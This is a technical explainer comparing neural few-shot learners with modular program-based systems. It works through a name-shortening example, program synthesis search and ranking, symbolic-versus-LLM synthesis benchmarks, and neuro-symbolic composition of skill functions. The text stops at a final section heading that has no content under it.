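# Neural few-shot learners and modular program-based systems: the trade-off between interpretability, control and capability

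## What are the two kinds of system, and what is being traded?

Few-shot learning means learning a new task from a handful of examples, usually fewer than ten. A neural few-shot learner passes the examples and the new case through a large neural network, which produces an answer directly, without an explicit rule. A program-based system runs explicit code that fits the examples, and people can read, test and change this code part by part. Many people think networks can do more while programs are easier to understand and govern, so choosing one means giving up some of what the other offers. How far this is true depends a good deal on what "understand", "govern" and "do more" mean.

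### One small task

Suppose a system sees two examples,

- "Ada Lovelace" → "A. Lovelace"
- "Alan Turing" → "A. Turing"

and has to give the output for "Grace Brewster Hopper".

A large language model, the kind of neural network behind today's chatbots, receives the two pairs and the new name as one piece of text and continues it, most likely with "G. Hopper". Its weights (the numbers that training settled) stay fixed throughout. Adapting to examples in the input in this way is in-context learning, and *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning* (2024) describes it as drawing the next output from a distribution that depends on the example pairs and the new input. With $\theta$ standing for the fixed weights, the model samples from

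$$p_\theta(\text{output} \mid \text{examples}, \text{new input})$$

Whatever the model computes about this task exists only as intermediate numbers during that one run, so there is no line about last words for anyone to read.

A program for the same task might be this Python:

```python
def initial(word):
    return word[0] + "."

def last_word(name):
    return name.split()[-1]

def shorten(name):
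    return initial(name.split()[0]) + " " + last_word(name)
```

`initial` and `last_word` are skill functions, which are named pieces of code with stated inputs and outputs. Each does one job, and a programmer can test it separately. `shorten` calls them and returns "G. Hopper".

Changing `[-1]` to `[1]` makes the code take the second word instead of the last. The program still gets both examples right, but for the new name it returns "G. Brewster". Every name in the examples has two words, so both rules fit, and a hundred more two-word names would not help. The examples are just as ambiguous for the network, and its training determines which answer it gives without leaving a readable record of the choice. In the program, the choice is written in the code, so someone who knows about middle names can catch the mistake.

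*RobustFill* (Devlin, Uesato and colleagues, 2017) includes a spreadsheet task in which "Laura Jane Jones" becomes "Jones, Laura". The program that solves it takes the last alphabetic word as the surname. One example with a middle name is enough to rule out a program that takes the second word instead. The paper describes fitting the examples as a necessary but not a sufficient condition for being the right program.

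Induction means finding a function $f$ with $f(x_{\text{train}}) = y_{\text{train}}$ and then outputting $f(x_{\text{test}})$. Transduction means predicting $y_{\text{test}}$ directly from the examples and $x_{\text{test}}$, without constructing any $f$. Li, Hu and colleagues (2024) give these definitions in *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning* and try both methods on ARC, a collection of coloured-grid puzzles with a few examples each. Their inductive system samples many candidate Python functions, discards those that fail on the examples, and runs one of the remaining functions on the test input. If none remain, the operator knows that the system has no answer. Transduction always gives an answer and offers no comparable check. The inductive check is imperfect, though, because about 9% of the sampled programs that fitted the examples still gave the wrong output on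 the test input.

Older papers use the term "induction" differently. Devlin and colleagues used "program induction" for the network that answers directly, on the theory that it forms a hidden program, and "program synthesis" for the network that writes code. Li and colleagues call the first approach transduction.

### Interpretability, controllability, capability

Interpretability is how far a person can tell what a system computes and predict what it will do on new inputs, which are two different abilities. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) uses "decomposability" to mean that each part of a model has an intuitive meaning, and "simulatability" to mean that a person can take in the whole model and step through its calculations in reasonable time. Someone with a week of Python could understand each part of the names program and step through the whole. In a system of four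 thousand such functions, each may still be readable while nobody can say what the whole system will do. Lipton concludes that rule-based systems and decision trees are not inherently interpretable, and that an unwieldy rule list can be less transparent than a compact neural network. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still sorts models by these distinctions, and caps the depth of its ordinary decision trees to keep them simulatable.

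Explaining one past output is a separate matter. If asked why it wrote "G. Hopper", a language model may reply that it kept the surname. That explanation could be useful, but it covers only one answer and doesn't establish whether the model will treat "Ludwig van Beethoven" the same way.

All of this can be measured. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, propose forward simulation, in which people see an explanation and an input and must predict the system's output, whether or not that output is correct. Someone who predicts that `shorten("Plato")` gives "P. Plato" has understood the program, even though the result is silly. In their counterfactual version, people must work out what change would produce a different output. To measure decomposability, *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) surveyed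 people about how a formula behaves as one of its variables moves within an interval, and scored the answers right or wrong. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) tests explanations of single answers. A predictor sees a question, the model's answer and a new question, and guesses how the model will answer the new question, first without the explanation and then with it. If the guesses don't improve, the explanation didn't help with prediction, however sensible it sounded.

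Controllability is how far an operator can change, restrict or guarantee behaviour without unwanted side effects. Changing behaviour is the least demanding of the three. An operator who wants the output "Hopper, G." changes one line of `shorten`, and can measure success by counting the inputs whose outputs changed as intended and those whose outputs changed when they should not have. Editing code can also cause unintended changes. If the operator edits `last_word` instead, every other program that calls it changes too.

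Forbidding an output is harder than reaching it, because forbidding requires that no possible input produces the output, whereas reaching it takes only one input that works. *GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) uses a definition from control theory, under which a model is controllable on a set of outputs if, from every starting state, some sequence of inputs reaches each output in the set. The language and image models tested seldom met this definition, even on simple tasks. The paper's sampling method, which treats the model as a black box, can also miss rare outputs. If outputs fall into ten categories, its formula calls for about 530 samples to be 95% sure of having seen every category that turns up at least 1% of the time. That many samples would probably miss a category that turns up once in ten thousand outputs, and even an output that rare may matter if it is forbidden.

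Guaranteeing behaviour requires a specification, which states precisely what a program must do, and verification, which checks the program against it by proof or, more weakly, by tests. A few minutes' reading of the names program is enough to prove that any input with at least one word gives an output that begins with the first character of the first word, followed by a full stop. The faulty `[1]` version also meets this guarantee whenever it returns anything, because a proof covers only what is specified and this specification doesn't mention surnames.

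Capability is the range of tasks a system can do, how often it succeeds, and how much computation it needs. Devlin and colleagues found that the ranking of the two approaches depended heavily on the metric. They typically gave each system four examples and six further inputs, and gave credit only if all six outputs were exactly right. Li and colleagues count a puzzle as solved if either of two tries is right, and their inductive system may sample 2,048 programs for each puzzle. A fair comparison therefore needs the same tasks, the same scoring and some account of how much computation each system uses.

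### The range between them

Most systems of interest fall between the pure cases. For example, a neural network may write the program. The network is then as opaque as any other, but people can still read, run and correct the code. Li and colleagues built their inductive and transductive systems from the same language model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, and trained it to output something different for each.

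A program may also call a network. Suppose we replace `last_word` with a function `surname` that uses a language model to identify the words in the surname. The program can then shorten "Ludwig van Beethoven" to "L. van Beethoven", which it could not do reliably by counting words. Readers can no longer predict the output from the code alone, but they can still see which part is opaque. A system that combines neural networks with explicit programs or logic in either way is called neuro-symbolic. In the survey *Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis*, Chaudhuri claims that such systems are more reliable, interpretable and verifiable than networks alone.

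Some guarantees still hold when code and neural networks are combined. Ordinary code can check that the output of `surname` is a run of words at the end of the input and use `last_word` if it isn't, so the final output has the required form even when the network is wrong. Chaudhuri describes a more general method, in which a verifier replaces the network with an arbitrary choice and proves that the surrounding program is safe for every possible choice. Other guarantees depend on the network. The method in *Active Learning for Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis* (2025) is guaranteed to find the right program if the true label is always among those the neural parts propose, which is a strong assumption.

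### What the trade-off claim asserts

A chart from a presentation by DARPA, the US defence research agency, suggests that performance and explainability pull against each other by their nature. Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, reproduce it and then ask what would have to hold for it to be right. Let $\mathcal{H}$ be all the models a learner may choose from, and $\mathcal{H}_I$ the subset that people judge interpretable. Write $R^\star$ for the lowest error rate that any model in a set achieves. Then

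$$R^\star(\mathcal{H}) \le R^\star(\mathcal{H}_I)$$

simply because the larger set contains the smaller. This is true and settles very little, since nobody gets the best model in the set. They get the one that learning finds from limited data, and its error has two components: the approximation error, which is $R^\star$ itself, and the estimation error, which is how far the learned model falls short of the best available. Insisting on readable models can only raise the approximation error or leave it alone. It can also lower the estimation error, because a smaller set offers fewer ways to fit accidents in the data. The sum can go either way. With two examples to learn from, the gain from a smaller set could be considerable, though a language model brings to those two examples everything it absorbed in training.

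Whether there is a trade-off is therefore an empirical question. *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024) says that accuracy trades off against interpretability when none of the accurate models is interpretable, and that the size of the trade-off is the accuracy lost by using an interpretable one. Extended to control, the claim is that, for a given set of tasks and given resources, every system whose behavior can be predicted or guaranteed to some standard is less capable than the best system that fails that standard. A single system that meets the standard and matches the best one would refute the claim for those tasks. A strong network outperforming a weak program does not confirm it, because a better program may exist.

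Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, accuses the statistician Leo Breiman of this mistake. Breiman argued in 2001 that accurate models must be complex. His evidence against decision trees came from CART, his own 1984 algorithm, which builds trees by rules of thumb, and newer methods find small trees that predict much better. Rudin also argues that when outcomes are partly random, many different models do about equally well, and among so many, some are likely to be simple. Even then, choosing a readable model can mean losing some accuracy. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.917 for an opaque model and 0.900 for a readable one, where AUC measures ranking accuracy and 1 is perfect.

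Rudin limits the argument to noisy problems and grants that enormous networks dominate vision and language, where the input determines the answer. The input also determines the answer in the names task. Two rules fit its examples equally well because there are too few examples, not because the data are noisy, and the rules disagree on the next name. Her argument is therefore little support for few-shot programs. Even when a simple model exists, finding it may be impractical. Dziugaite and colleagues point to cases where finding a short logical formula that fits the data is computationally intractable, while finding a longer one is easy.

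### From expert systems to language models

Program-based systems came first. The expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s ran on rules that people had to write by hand. MYCIN, which diagnosed blood infections, had about 450 rules and matched some specialists. Large collections of rules became hard to maintain, and the systems failed on cases outside their field. From 1969 on, researchers in program synthesis, the automatic construction of programs, worked on deriving code from formal specifications. Writing the specification was often harder than writing the program, so later systems used examples instead. The best-known result is FlashFill, which rewrites columns of text in Microsoft Excel after the user has filled in a few cells.

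Neural networks overtook hand-built systems in vision and speech after 2012, but they needed a great deal of data. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), their poor performance on few-shot tasks served as evidence that humans learn differently, by building models from prior knowledge. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced OpenAI's language model GPT-3, used "few" more loosely, typically for 10 to 100 examples, and left the model's weights unchanged. It found that larger models gained more from examples than smaller ones did. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the ability to learn this way first appeared at around 100 billion parameters.

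The same networks also learned to write programs, and the two lines of work have since merged. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024), the report on that year's ARC competition, found that the top scores all relied on both induction and transduction. Coding agents now write a program, run it, and revise it based on the result.

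## How is a program found from a few examples?

A synthesizer is the software that constructs the program. It needs a language for the programs, a way to generate candidates, and a rule for choosing among the candidates that fit the examples. The names task from the previous section is small enough to work through by hand.

### A complete search

In a simple example language, a program joins up to three pieces of text. A piece can be the first, second, second-last or last word of the input, or the initial of one of those words, which gives eight options. Two fixed strings, the letter "A" and a full stop followed by a space, bring the total to ten. The language therefore has 10 programs of length one, 100 of length two and 1,000 of length three, or 1,110 in all.

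The synthesizer runs every program on "Ada Lovelace", discards those that don't print "A. Lovelace", and repeats the test with "Alan Turing". Six programs survive. All of them put the full stop in the middle, but they get the letter and the surname from different places, and on "Grace Brewster Hopper" they give six different answers:

| Where the letter comes from | Surname is the last word | Surname is the second word |
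|---|---|---|
| Initial of the first word | G. Hopper | G. Brewster |
| Initial of the second-last word | B. Hopper | B. Brewster |
| The fixed letter "A" | A. Hopper | A. Brewster |

The examples don't rule out the bottom row, silly as it looks, because Ada and Alan both begin with A. The synthesizer still has to rank the six candidates and run the one it ranks highest.

Trying every program works here only because the language is tiny. With 20 operations there are $20^4 = 160{,}000$ sequences of length 4 and $20^8 = 2.56 \times 10^{10}$ of length 8. A computer that tests a million programs a second would need 0.16 seconds for length 4, about seven hours for length 8, and about 130 years for length 12.

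The order in which a search builds programs can help a little. A bottom-up search combines small finished programs into larger ones. A top-down search starts with an empty program and fills in its gaps one at a time, so it can abandon a partial program once it can show that no completion would work. Neither method is enough for long programs, so synthesizers combine them with other ways of shrinking or steering the search.

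### Restricting the language

A domain-specific language is a small programming language whose operations suit one kind of task. Gulwani designed the language behind FlashFill after studying requests on Excel help forums (*Automating String Processing in Spreadsheets Using Input-Output Examples*, 2011). Its programs cut out substrings, insert fixed text, join the results, loop, and choose between cases. A program specifies where a substring starts or ends by describing the text on either side of that point. The patterns it uses exclude alternatives and allow only simple repetition, so that the synthesizer can quickly list every pattern that matches at a given point.

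What remains can still do a harder version of the names task. One of Gulwani's programs turns "Dr. Eran Yahav" into "Yahav, E." and "Bill Gates, Sr." into "Gates, B." It takes the initial from the first word not followed by a full stop. The surname is the word before the comma, or the last word if there is no comma.

Even in a restricted language, a huge number of programs can fit one example. FlashFill stores them all in a graph instead of listing them one by one. *Spreadsheet Data Manipulation Using Examples* (Gulwani, Harris and Singh, 2012) describes this graph, which has a node for each position in the output and an edge for each stretch of text between two positions. Each edge holds every expression that produces its stretch, and a program is a path from start to finish with one expression chosen from each edge. This works because the choice of expression for one part of the output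 doesn't restrict the choice for another.

"A. Lovelace" has 11 characters, so its graph has 12 nodes and 66 edges. If every edge held ten expressions, the graph would store 660 expressions and represent $10 \times 11^{10}$ programs, about 260 billion. The synthesizer builds one graph for each example and intersects the graphs to find the programs that fit all the examples. If no program fits them all, it sorts the examples into groups and looks for a condition that distinguishes the groups.

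Gulwani's prototype averaged less than a tenth of a second per round. In *Synthesis of Data Completion Scripts using Finite Tree Automata*, Wang, Dillig and Singh (2017) made the stored sets even more compact by letting programs share more parts.

Somebody has to design the language, and a task that needs a missing operation can't be solved in it. Removing operations can also be counterproductive because, as Gulwani points out, a richer language may have a short program for a task that requires a long one in a poorer language.

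### Steering with a neural network

A neural network trained on many solved tasks can use the examples to estimate which operations are likely to come next in the program. Chaudhuri treats RobustFill as an early case. Its network assigns probabilities to programs, and a beam search produces the candidates by carrying forward only the most probable partial programs.

Suppose the right program has eight steps and the network gives each correct step a probability of one half. The whole program then has a probability of 1/256. No more than 256 programs can be that probable, because probabilities can't add up to more than one. A search that tries programs in order of probability therefore finds the right one within 256 attempts, whereas a blind search might need 25.6 billion.

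If the network underestimates even one correct step, giving it a probability of 1/1000, the limit rises to 128,000 attempts. If it gives the step a probability of zero, the search never reaches the program. The network affects only the order of the search, and every candidate still has to pass the same test on the examples.

Neural networks can also help evaluate unfinished programs. Chaudhuri describes NEAR, a system that fills the gaps in a half-written program with small neural networks and trains them on the data. The remaining error estimates how well the best finished version could do. NEAR needs a labelled dataset, so it suits larger problems than the names task.

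### Sampling from a language model

A large language model can write whole programs in an ordinary language such as Python, so nobody has to design a special one. The inductive system of Li and colleagues works this way, keeping only the samples that fit the examples. If one sample in a thousand is right and the samples are independent, the 2,048 programs it may sample for a puzzle include at least one right program with probability

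$$1 - 0.999^{2048} \approx 0.87$$

If only one program in a million is right, the probability of finding one drops to about 0.2%. Success therefore depends a good deal on whether the solution resembles code the model saw in training. Chaudhuri regards finding programs with an entirely new structure as a hard open problem.

Many of the sampled programs will do the same thing with different code. AlphaCode, DeepMind's system for programming competitions, uses a second network to generate extra inputs, then groups the programs that give the same outputs on those inputs and picks one from each group.

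### Adding functions to the language

The methods described so far use a fixed language. Library learning extends the language by turning code that recurs in earlier solutions into new functions. DreamCoder, the best-known system of this kind, starts with a few basic operations and a collection of tasks. It solves the tasks it can, searches the solutions for repeated fragments, and adds them to its library as new functions. It also trains a network on its solutions to guide the next round of search.

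Chaudhuri gives an example of two solutions whose code differs only in the characters involved. One replaces every full stop in a text with a hyphen, and the other replaces every hyphen with a comma. DreamCoder turns those characters into inputs, which produces a general function that replaces any character with any other.

Programs often share structure that is hard to see, so DreamCoder first rewrites them into equivalent forms that may have more in common. On a set of physics equations, it built functions for adding vectors and taking dot products from general list and arithmetic operations. Stitch, a later system, finds shared fragments directly with a top-down search and is several orders of magnitude faster. LILO combines Stitch with a language model, which writes candidate programs and gives the new functions readable names.

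Library learning can greatly shorten a search. Suppose an eight-step program contains the same three-step fragment twice. Saving the fragment as a function reduces the program to four steps. With this function added to the original 20 operations, there are $21^4 = 194{,}481$ possible four-step programs, compared with 25.6 billion eight-step programs without it. But every added function also gives the search one more option at every step. With 100 new functions, the number of four-step programs rises to about 207 million, so a large library helps only if later tasks use its functions.

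### Why prefer short programs?

Gulwani and colleagues rank the fitting programs by a version of Occam's razor, preferring smaller and more general ones. Description length makes this preference exact. It is the number of bits needed to write a program down in an agreed code, and a program of $L$ bits gets a weight of $2^{-L}$, so each extra bit halves the weight. When programs are allowed to make mistakes, the quantity to minimise is

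$$L(\text{program}) + L(\text{examples} \mid \text{program})$$

where the second term counts the bits needed to correct the program's wrong outputs. For a program that fits every example, this term is zero.

Here is a simple code for the names programs. Two bits say whether the next item is a word, an initial, a fixed string or the end of the program. Two more bits say which word. Each character of a fixed string takes six bits, and so does the marker that ends the string. The intended program then costs

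$$\underbrace{4}_{\text{first initial}} + \underbrace{20}_{\text{". "}} + \underbrace{4}_{\text{last word}} + \underbrace{2}_{\text{end}} = 30 \text{ bits}$$

A program that begins with the fixed text "A. " takes 32 bits, so it gets a quarter of the weight of the 30-bit rule. Storing the two outputs, "A. Lovelace" and "A. Turing", would take at least 132 bits, and more with every new example, while the rule would stay at 30.

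Program length alone doesn't determine how to handle a middle name, because selecting the second word takes as many bits as selecting the last, and four of the six surviving programs tie at 30 bits. To break the tie, the code has to reflect what people usually want. Suppose that in past tasks people wanted the last word half the time, the first a quarter of the time, and the second and second-last an eighth each. An efficient code gives more common choices fewer bits, here 1, 2, 3 and 3 respectively. The intended program is now 29 bits long, its nearest rival 30, and the program that would print "G. Brewster" 31.

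So favoring short programs partly means favoring whatever the language can express briefly. If the language's designer had included an operation for second words, the ranking could have been reversed. *Programming by Examples (and its Applications in Data Wrangling)* describes systems that use machine learning to rank the programs that fit the examples.

The same arithmetic can determine which functions belong in a library. A three-step fragment that occurs in five solutions takes up 15 symbols. Storing it once and calling it five times takes 8. A two-step fragment that occurs twice takes 4 symbols either way, so there is no point in adding it.

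### When a program fits and is still wrong

Gulwani describes a user on a help forum who wanted to extract numbers such as 865-000-0000 from messy rows of text. An expert wrote a program that took the 12 characters after the first closing bracket. It fitted the user's examples but failed on a row with no bracket. The expert's next program found the first hyphen and took the three characters before it and the eight after, which worked until a row included the name "GEDA-MARY". A program that looked for three characters, a hyphen, three characters, a hyphen and four characters finally worked.

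That program may not be exactly right either. A version that accepts only digits, or only numbers beginning with 865, might have given the same results on every row the user had and differed only on new data.

Some additional examples help more than others. In the names task, adding "Emmy Noether" → "E. Noether" removes two of the six surviving programs, while adding "Grace Brewster Hopper" → "G. Hopper" instead removes five. Gulwani reports that FlashFill typically needed one to four rounds of examples, and the user corrected an output in each round.

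If no more examples are available, the surviving programs can vote. On "Emmy Noether", four of the six print "E. Noether" and two print "A. Noether", so the majority is right. On "Grace Brewster Hopper", all six print different outputs, so the vote is tied. Weighting each program by $2^{-L}$, with the bit costs based on past tasks, gives "G. Hopper" the largest share, 16/35 or about 46%, but a careful operator would want to know the margin.

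Voting can't help when every program that fits the examples gives the wrong output. This happens with "Ludwig van Beethoven", because no program in the small language can print an initial followed by a two-word surname.

It is often better to ask the user. The Excel add-ins that Gulwani and colleagues built can run all the programs that fit the examples on each new row and highlight the rows where the outputs differ, so the user needn't check the whole sheet. A synthesizer can also construct a distinguishing input, one on which two fitting programs disagree, and ask the user for the correct output. A three-word name is a good input to ask about here because all six programs give different outputs for it. Asking requires a user who is present and knows the answer, and highlighting misses any row on which all the programs make the same mistake.

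### Symbolic search against language models

A formal specification removes much of this ambiguity, since any program that satisfies it is acceptable. It also makes search algorithms easier to compare with language models, because software can check the answers. *Can LLMs Perform Synthesis?* (Egolf, Zhou and Tripakis, 2026) makes this comparison on four kinds of task. For each kind, it uses a leading symbolic tool, one that searches with logic and enumeration and without a neural network.

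The symbolic tools ran on ordinary processors. Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model with 32 billion parameters, ran on a powerful graphics chip and answered the same prompt repeatedly until an answer passed the checker or time ran out. OpenAI's GPT-5 had one attempt at each task. The time limit was 10 minutes, or 15 for recursive functions (functions that call themselves). The table shows the number of tasks solved, with the average time per solved task in brackets.

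| Kind of task | Tasks | Symbolic tool | Qwen 32B | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controllers that obey rules about behaviour over time | 433 | 396 (4.6 s) | 50 (165 s) | 229 (107 s) |
| Functions, some restricted to a set grammar | 148 | 137 (1.8 s) | 96 (28 s) | 143 (29 s) |
| Missing parts of protocols for distributed systems | 171 | 140 (71 s) | 102 (35 s) | 136 (102 s) |
| Missing parts of recursive functions | 42 | 41 (39 s) | 39 (9 s) | 41 (48 s) |

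The symbolic tools beat Qwen everywhere, but they were far ahead of GPT-5 only on controllers. The checker couldn't confirm 42 of their 396 controllers within ten minutes, although the tool's method is supposed to guarantee correctness. GPT-5's results also depended heavily on the output language. It solved 229 controller problems in a readable modelling language, but only 150 when Egolf and colleagues asked for a terse circuit format. In that format, 145 of its other answers had syntax errors.

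The average times leave out failed tasks, which makes Qwen look faster than it was overall. On protocols, its average time was about half the symbolic tool's, but it also reached the ten-minute limit on 69 tasks. With failures included, Qwen ran for 44,973 seconds to solve 102 tasks, and the symbolic tool ran for 28,532 seconds to solve 140.

Qwen spent much of its time repeating answers. For one recursive function, it gave 516 answers, only two of them distinct. An enumerative search can be built never to try the same program twice. However, Egolf and colleagues didn't feed Qwen's failed attempts back to it, and a loop that did might waste less time.

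A grammar helps a symbolic tool by reducing the number of programs it has to try, but it hindered the language models by giving them one more requirement to meet. When Egolf and colleagues dropped the grammar from the protocol tasks, the number solved rose from 136 to 149 for GPT-5 and from 102 to 133 for Qwen.

Several things limit what can be concluded from these numbers. The protocol and recursion tasks come from the suites on which Egolf and Tripakis had tested their own symbolic tools, and the tasks in the second row come from the code repository of the symbolic tool that competed on them. The hardware favoured the language models, but GPT-5 had only one attempt. A complete specification also gives a system much more information than two examples do, so the results are weak evidence about tasks like the names one. The finding that the methods fail on different tasks does seem solid.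 Together they solved 147 of the 148 tasks in the second row, which is a good argument for running both.

*Symbolic Synthesis with Token-Level LLM Guidance* (Egolf and Tripakis, 2026) puts a language model inside the symbolic search. The system writes recursive functions to satisfy given logical properties. At each gap in a half-written program, it converts the model's probabilities for the next piece of text into probabilities for the operations that the grammar allows. It then adds a small amount to each operation's probability so that none is zero.

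The system also tests unfinished programs. Suppose the task is to add an item to the end of a list, and the program so far returns an empty list whenever the input list is empty. The result must contain the new item, so every way of finishing this program is wrong, and the search drops them all at once. Each failure lowers the probability of the choices that led to it.

With two minutes per task, the combination of search and Qwen2.5-Coder 32B solved 30 of 32 tasks. The best version of the search without a language model solved 22, and Qwen alone solved none. That zero is a little misleading, because none of Qwen's 397 answers was a complete program in the required grammar. Qwen solved up to three tasks when software forced it to follow the grammar, which is the fairer comparison.

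The gain didn't carry over to every model. Qwen3.6-27B, a newer model, solved 19 tasks with the combined method and between 19 and 21 with grammar enforcement alone. Egolf and Tripakis suggest that the model may be too confident in its first choices for the search to correct it, but they haven't tested this. GPT-5.5, a much larger model from OpenAI, solved all 32 tasks on the first attempt with its reasoning mode on and no search. Egolf and Tripakis say their method is for small models that people can run on their own hardware, and isn't meant to compete with models like GPT-5.5.

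## How are skill functions combined, and where do neural parts come in?

The programs in the previous section only cut and joined text, so a person could have written every operation by hand. Nobody can write out by hand how to recognise a mug in a photograph, so a program that answers questions about pictures needs neural networks for some of its steps, as well as a way to determine which step comes next. Existing systems do this in quite different ways, and it helps to compare their inputs, what each part passes to the next, and their outputs.

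### A program that calls neural networks

In the simplest design, ordinary code fixes the order of the steps and neural networks process the images. Neural module networks, from 2015, turn a question into an arrangement of small networks. Most of these pass on an attention map, a grid of numbers that marks which parts of the picture matter, and the last one produces the answer. In two later systems, VisProg and ViperGPT, a language model receives the question, but not the picture, and writes a program that calls ready-made vision networks. These programs pass boxes, cropped images, words and numbers between steps, all of which people can inspect.

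Suppose the question is "How many of the mugs on the shelf are blue?" A program in the style of ViperGPT could be:

```python
def answer(image):
    shelf = find(image, "shelf")[0]
    mugs = find(crop(image, shelf), "mug")
    blue = [m for m in mugs if check(m, "Is this mug blue?")]
    return len(blue)
```

`find` and `check` call neural networks, and the rest is ordinary code. The photograph shows four mugs on the shelf, two of them blue, but the program returns 1. We can find out why by reading a log of the intermediate values.

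| Call | Value passed on | What a person sees |
|---|---|---|
| `find` the shelf | one box | correct |
| `find` the mugs | boxes A, B, C and D | correct |
| `check` A | yes | blue |
| `check` B | no | white |
| `check` C | no | blue, in shadow |
| `check` D | no | green |
| `len(blue)` | 1 | should be 2 |

The mistake is in the call on mug C. The operator can confirm this by changing that one value to "yes" and rerunning the rest of the program, which then returns 2. But the log doesn't show why `check` failed on C, and it is only a guess that the shadow caused it.

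A program can return the right answer even when some of its steps are wrong. If `check` had also mistaken the green mug for a blue one, the program would have returned 2, and nobody looking only at answers would have noticed either mistake. The program itself can also be wrong. This one treats "on the shelf" as "inside the box around the shelf", so it would wrongly count a mug hanging from a hook in front of the shelf, even if every call returned the correct result.

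### A neural controller that chooses the next function

Reed and de Freitas (2015), in *Neural Programmer-Interpreters*, let a neural network choose the steps as well. At each step, the network takes in a vector identifying the current program, that program's arguments, and an encoding of what it can observe. It outputs the probability that the current program has finished, a key for looking up the next program in memory, and arguments for that next program. If the probability of having finished exceeds 0.5, control returns to the calling program, as it does in ordinary code.

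To add 96 and 125, the program ADD calls ADD1 on the rightmost column. Since 6 + 5 = 11, ADD1 writes a 1 and calls CARRY, which writes another 1 in the carry row. LSHIFT then moves all the pointers one column to the left, and ADD1 runs again.

The steps in this log look like school arithmetic, but each "program" is a vector of numbers rather than code, and the network's weights determine whether CARRY runs. A person can therefore read what the network did only after it has run. The names come from the training data, which spelled out the correct sequence of calls for each example. The design does have strengths. One network learned 21 programs for adding, sorting and rotating 3D models, and after training on lists of up to twenty numbers, it could sort much longer ones.

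*Combining Modular Skills in Multitask Learning* (Ponti, Sordoni and colleagues, 2022) defines a skill as a block of network parameters rather than a function. The model for each task adds the average of the relevant blocks to a shared base. Because the blocks are averaged rather than applied in sequence, there are no intermediate values to inspect.

### Passing on probabilities

The mug program passes on only a yes or no, so if `check` gave "not blue" a probability of just 51% for mug C, the program would discard the fact that it was nearly a tie. DeepProbLog, a programming language from 2018, keeps the probabilities. Its neural networks pass every possible label, with its probability, to a logic program, which adds up the probabilities of all the ways to reach an answer.

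Take the task of adding two handwritten digits. Suppose the network reads the first image as 3 with probability 0.6 and as 8 with probability 0.4, and the second as 5 with probability 0.9 and as 0 with probability 0.1. The total can be 8 in two ways, as 3 + 5 or 8 + 0, so

$$P(\text{total} = 8) = 0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.1 = 0.58$$

The total of 13 has a probability of 0.36. If 13 is the right answer, training changes the network's weights to make 13 more probable, which also makes the network more likely to read the first image as an 8. Nobody has to label the individual digits. The number of possible combinations grows quickly as sums get longer, so Scallop, a related language, can keep only the most probable ones.

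In *Differentiable Programs with Neural Libraries* (2016), Gaunt, Brockschmidt and colleagues learned the program and the neural networks together. In one task, the system gets a two-by-two grid of handwritten digits and only the sum of the right-hand column. It has to learn to read digits and find a short program that moves right, reads, moves down, reads, and adds. When trained on a single task with 1,000 grids, both this system and the purely neural ones reached only around 40% accuracy, but all of them could learn the task properly with 4,000 or more. Success with little data therefore depended on learning from earlier tasks. The system with a readable program carried more over from those tasks because every task used the same two image readers.

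Gaunt and colleagues had to introduce new image-reading networks one at a time. If a program can choose freely among several untrained networks, they learn as if they were one large network and can't usefully be split into separate functions afterwards.

Training on final answers alone doesn't always determine what each part learns. If the training data gave only whether a total was odd or even, a digit reader could confuse 3 with 5 without ever making the final answer wrong, because both are odd. The log would still list the reader's output as a digit, which would mislead anyone tracing an error.

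### An agent that writes its own functions

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, treat Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, as the standard example of a system that builds its own skill library. One part of Voyager proposes increasingly difficult tasks. For each task, a language model receives a description of the task, the state of the game, and the stored functions whose descriptions best match. The model then writes a new JavaScript function, which can call the stored ones, and the game runs it. If the function works, Voyager stores it in the library with a description in plain English. If it fails, the model receives the errors and tries again.

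Each task Voyager completes changes the game world and adds a function to its library for later tasks. The model's weights stay fixed, so everything Voyager keeps from its experience is in the library, where people can read it. But retrieval depends on the functions' descriptions, so a function with a misleading description will be retrieved for the wrong tasks, however good its code is.

### Where composition breaks

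If a program has ten steps and each succeeds 95% of the time, independently of the others, the whole program succeeds with probability

$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$$

Without the independence assumption, the overall success rate could be anything from 50% to 95%. It is 95% if all ten steps fail on the same 5% of inputs, such as very dark photographs, and 50% if no two steps ever fail on the same input, because the failures then add up.

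Real steps are seldom independent. The mug program uses the same network to check every mug, so bad lighting affects all the checks at once. A step's accuracy also depends on its input. If `find` draws a bad box, `check` gets half a mug, and a 95% success rate measured on whole mugs no longer applies. Proofs about single functions are limited in the same way, because each holds only for inputs that meet its assumptions. Some mistakes are harmless, however, such as mistaking a white mug for a grey one when the program is counting blue mugs.

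A system can also build independence into its mathematics. Gaunt and colleagues calculate the probabilities for a sum by multiplying the probabilities of the two numbers. Suppose a program adds a stored digit to itself, and the digit is 3 or 8 with equal probability. The true total is 6 or 16, but their formula gives 11 a probability of one half. DeepProbLog avoids this error by treating the digit as a single unknown wherever it appears. It still treats two different images as independent, which is doubtful if the same person wrote both digits badly.

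Retrying failed steps can help. If the program detects every failure and retries once, a step's success rate rises from 95% to 99.75%, and ten such steps all succeed about 97.5% of the time. This calculation also assumes independent failures, but running the same network on the same crop will usually repeat the mistake, so the second attempt needs a different method or a better image.

Information can also get lost between functions. `check` receives only the cropped image of the mug, so it can't tell whether that mug is the one nearest the kettle. Passing the whole photograph would solve this but make `check` harder to test, because its answer could then depend on anything in the scene.

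Sometimes the necessary function doesn't exist. Answering "Which mug would hold the most coffee?" requires estimating volume, which neither `find` nor `check` can do. A programmer or a language model may be able to build the missing function from existing operations. Otherwise, the program can send the whole question to a general vision network, but the operator then has no trace of the most important part of the process.

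### Do later tasks use the stored functions?

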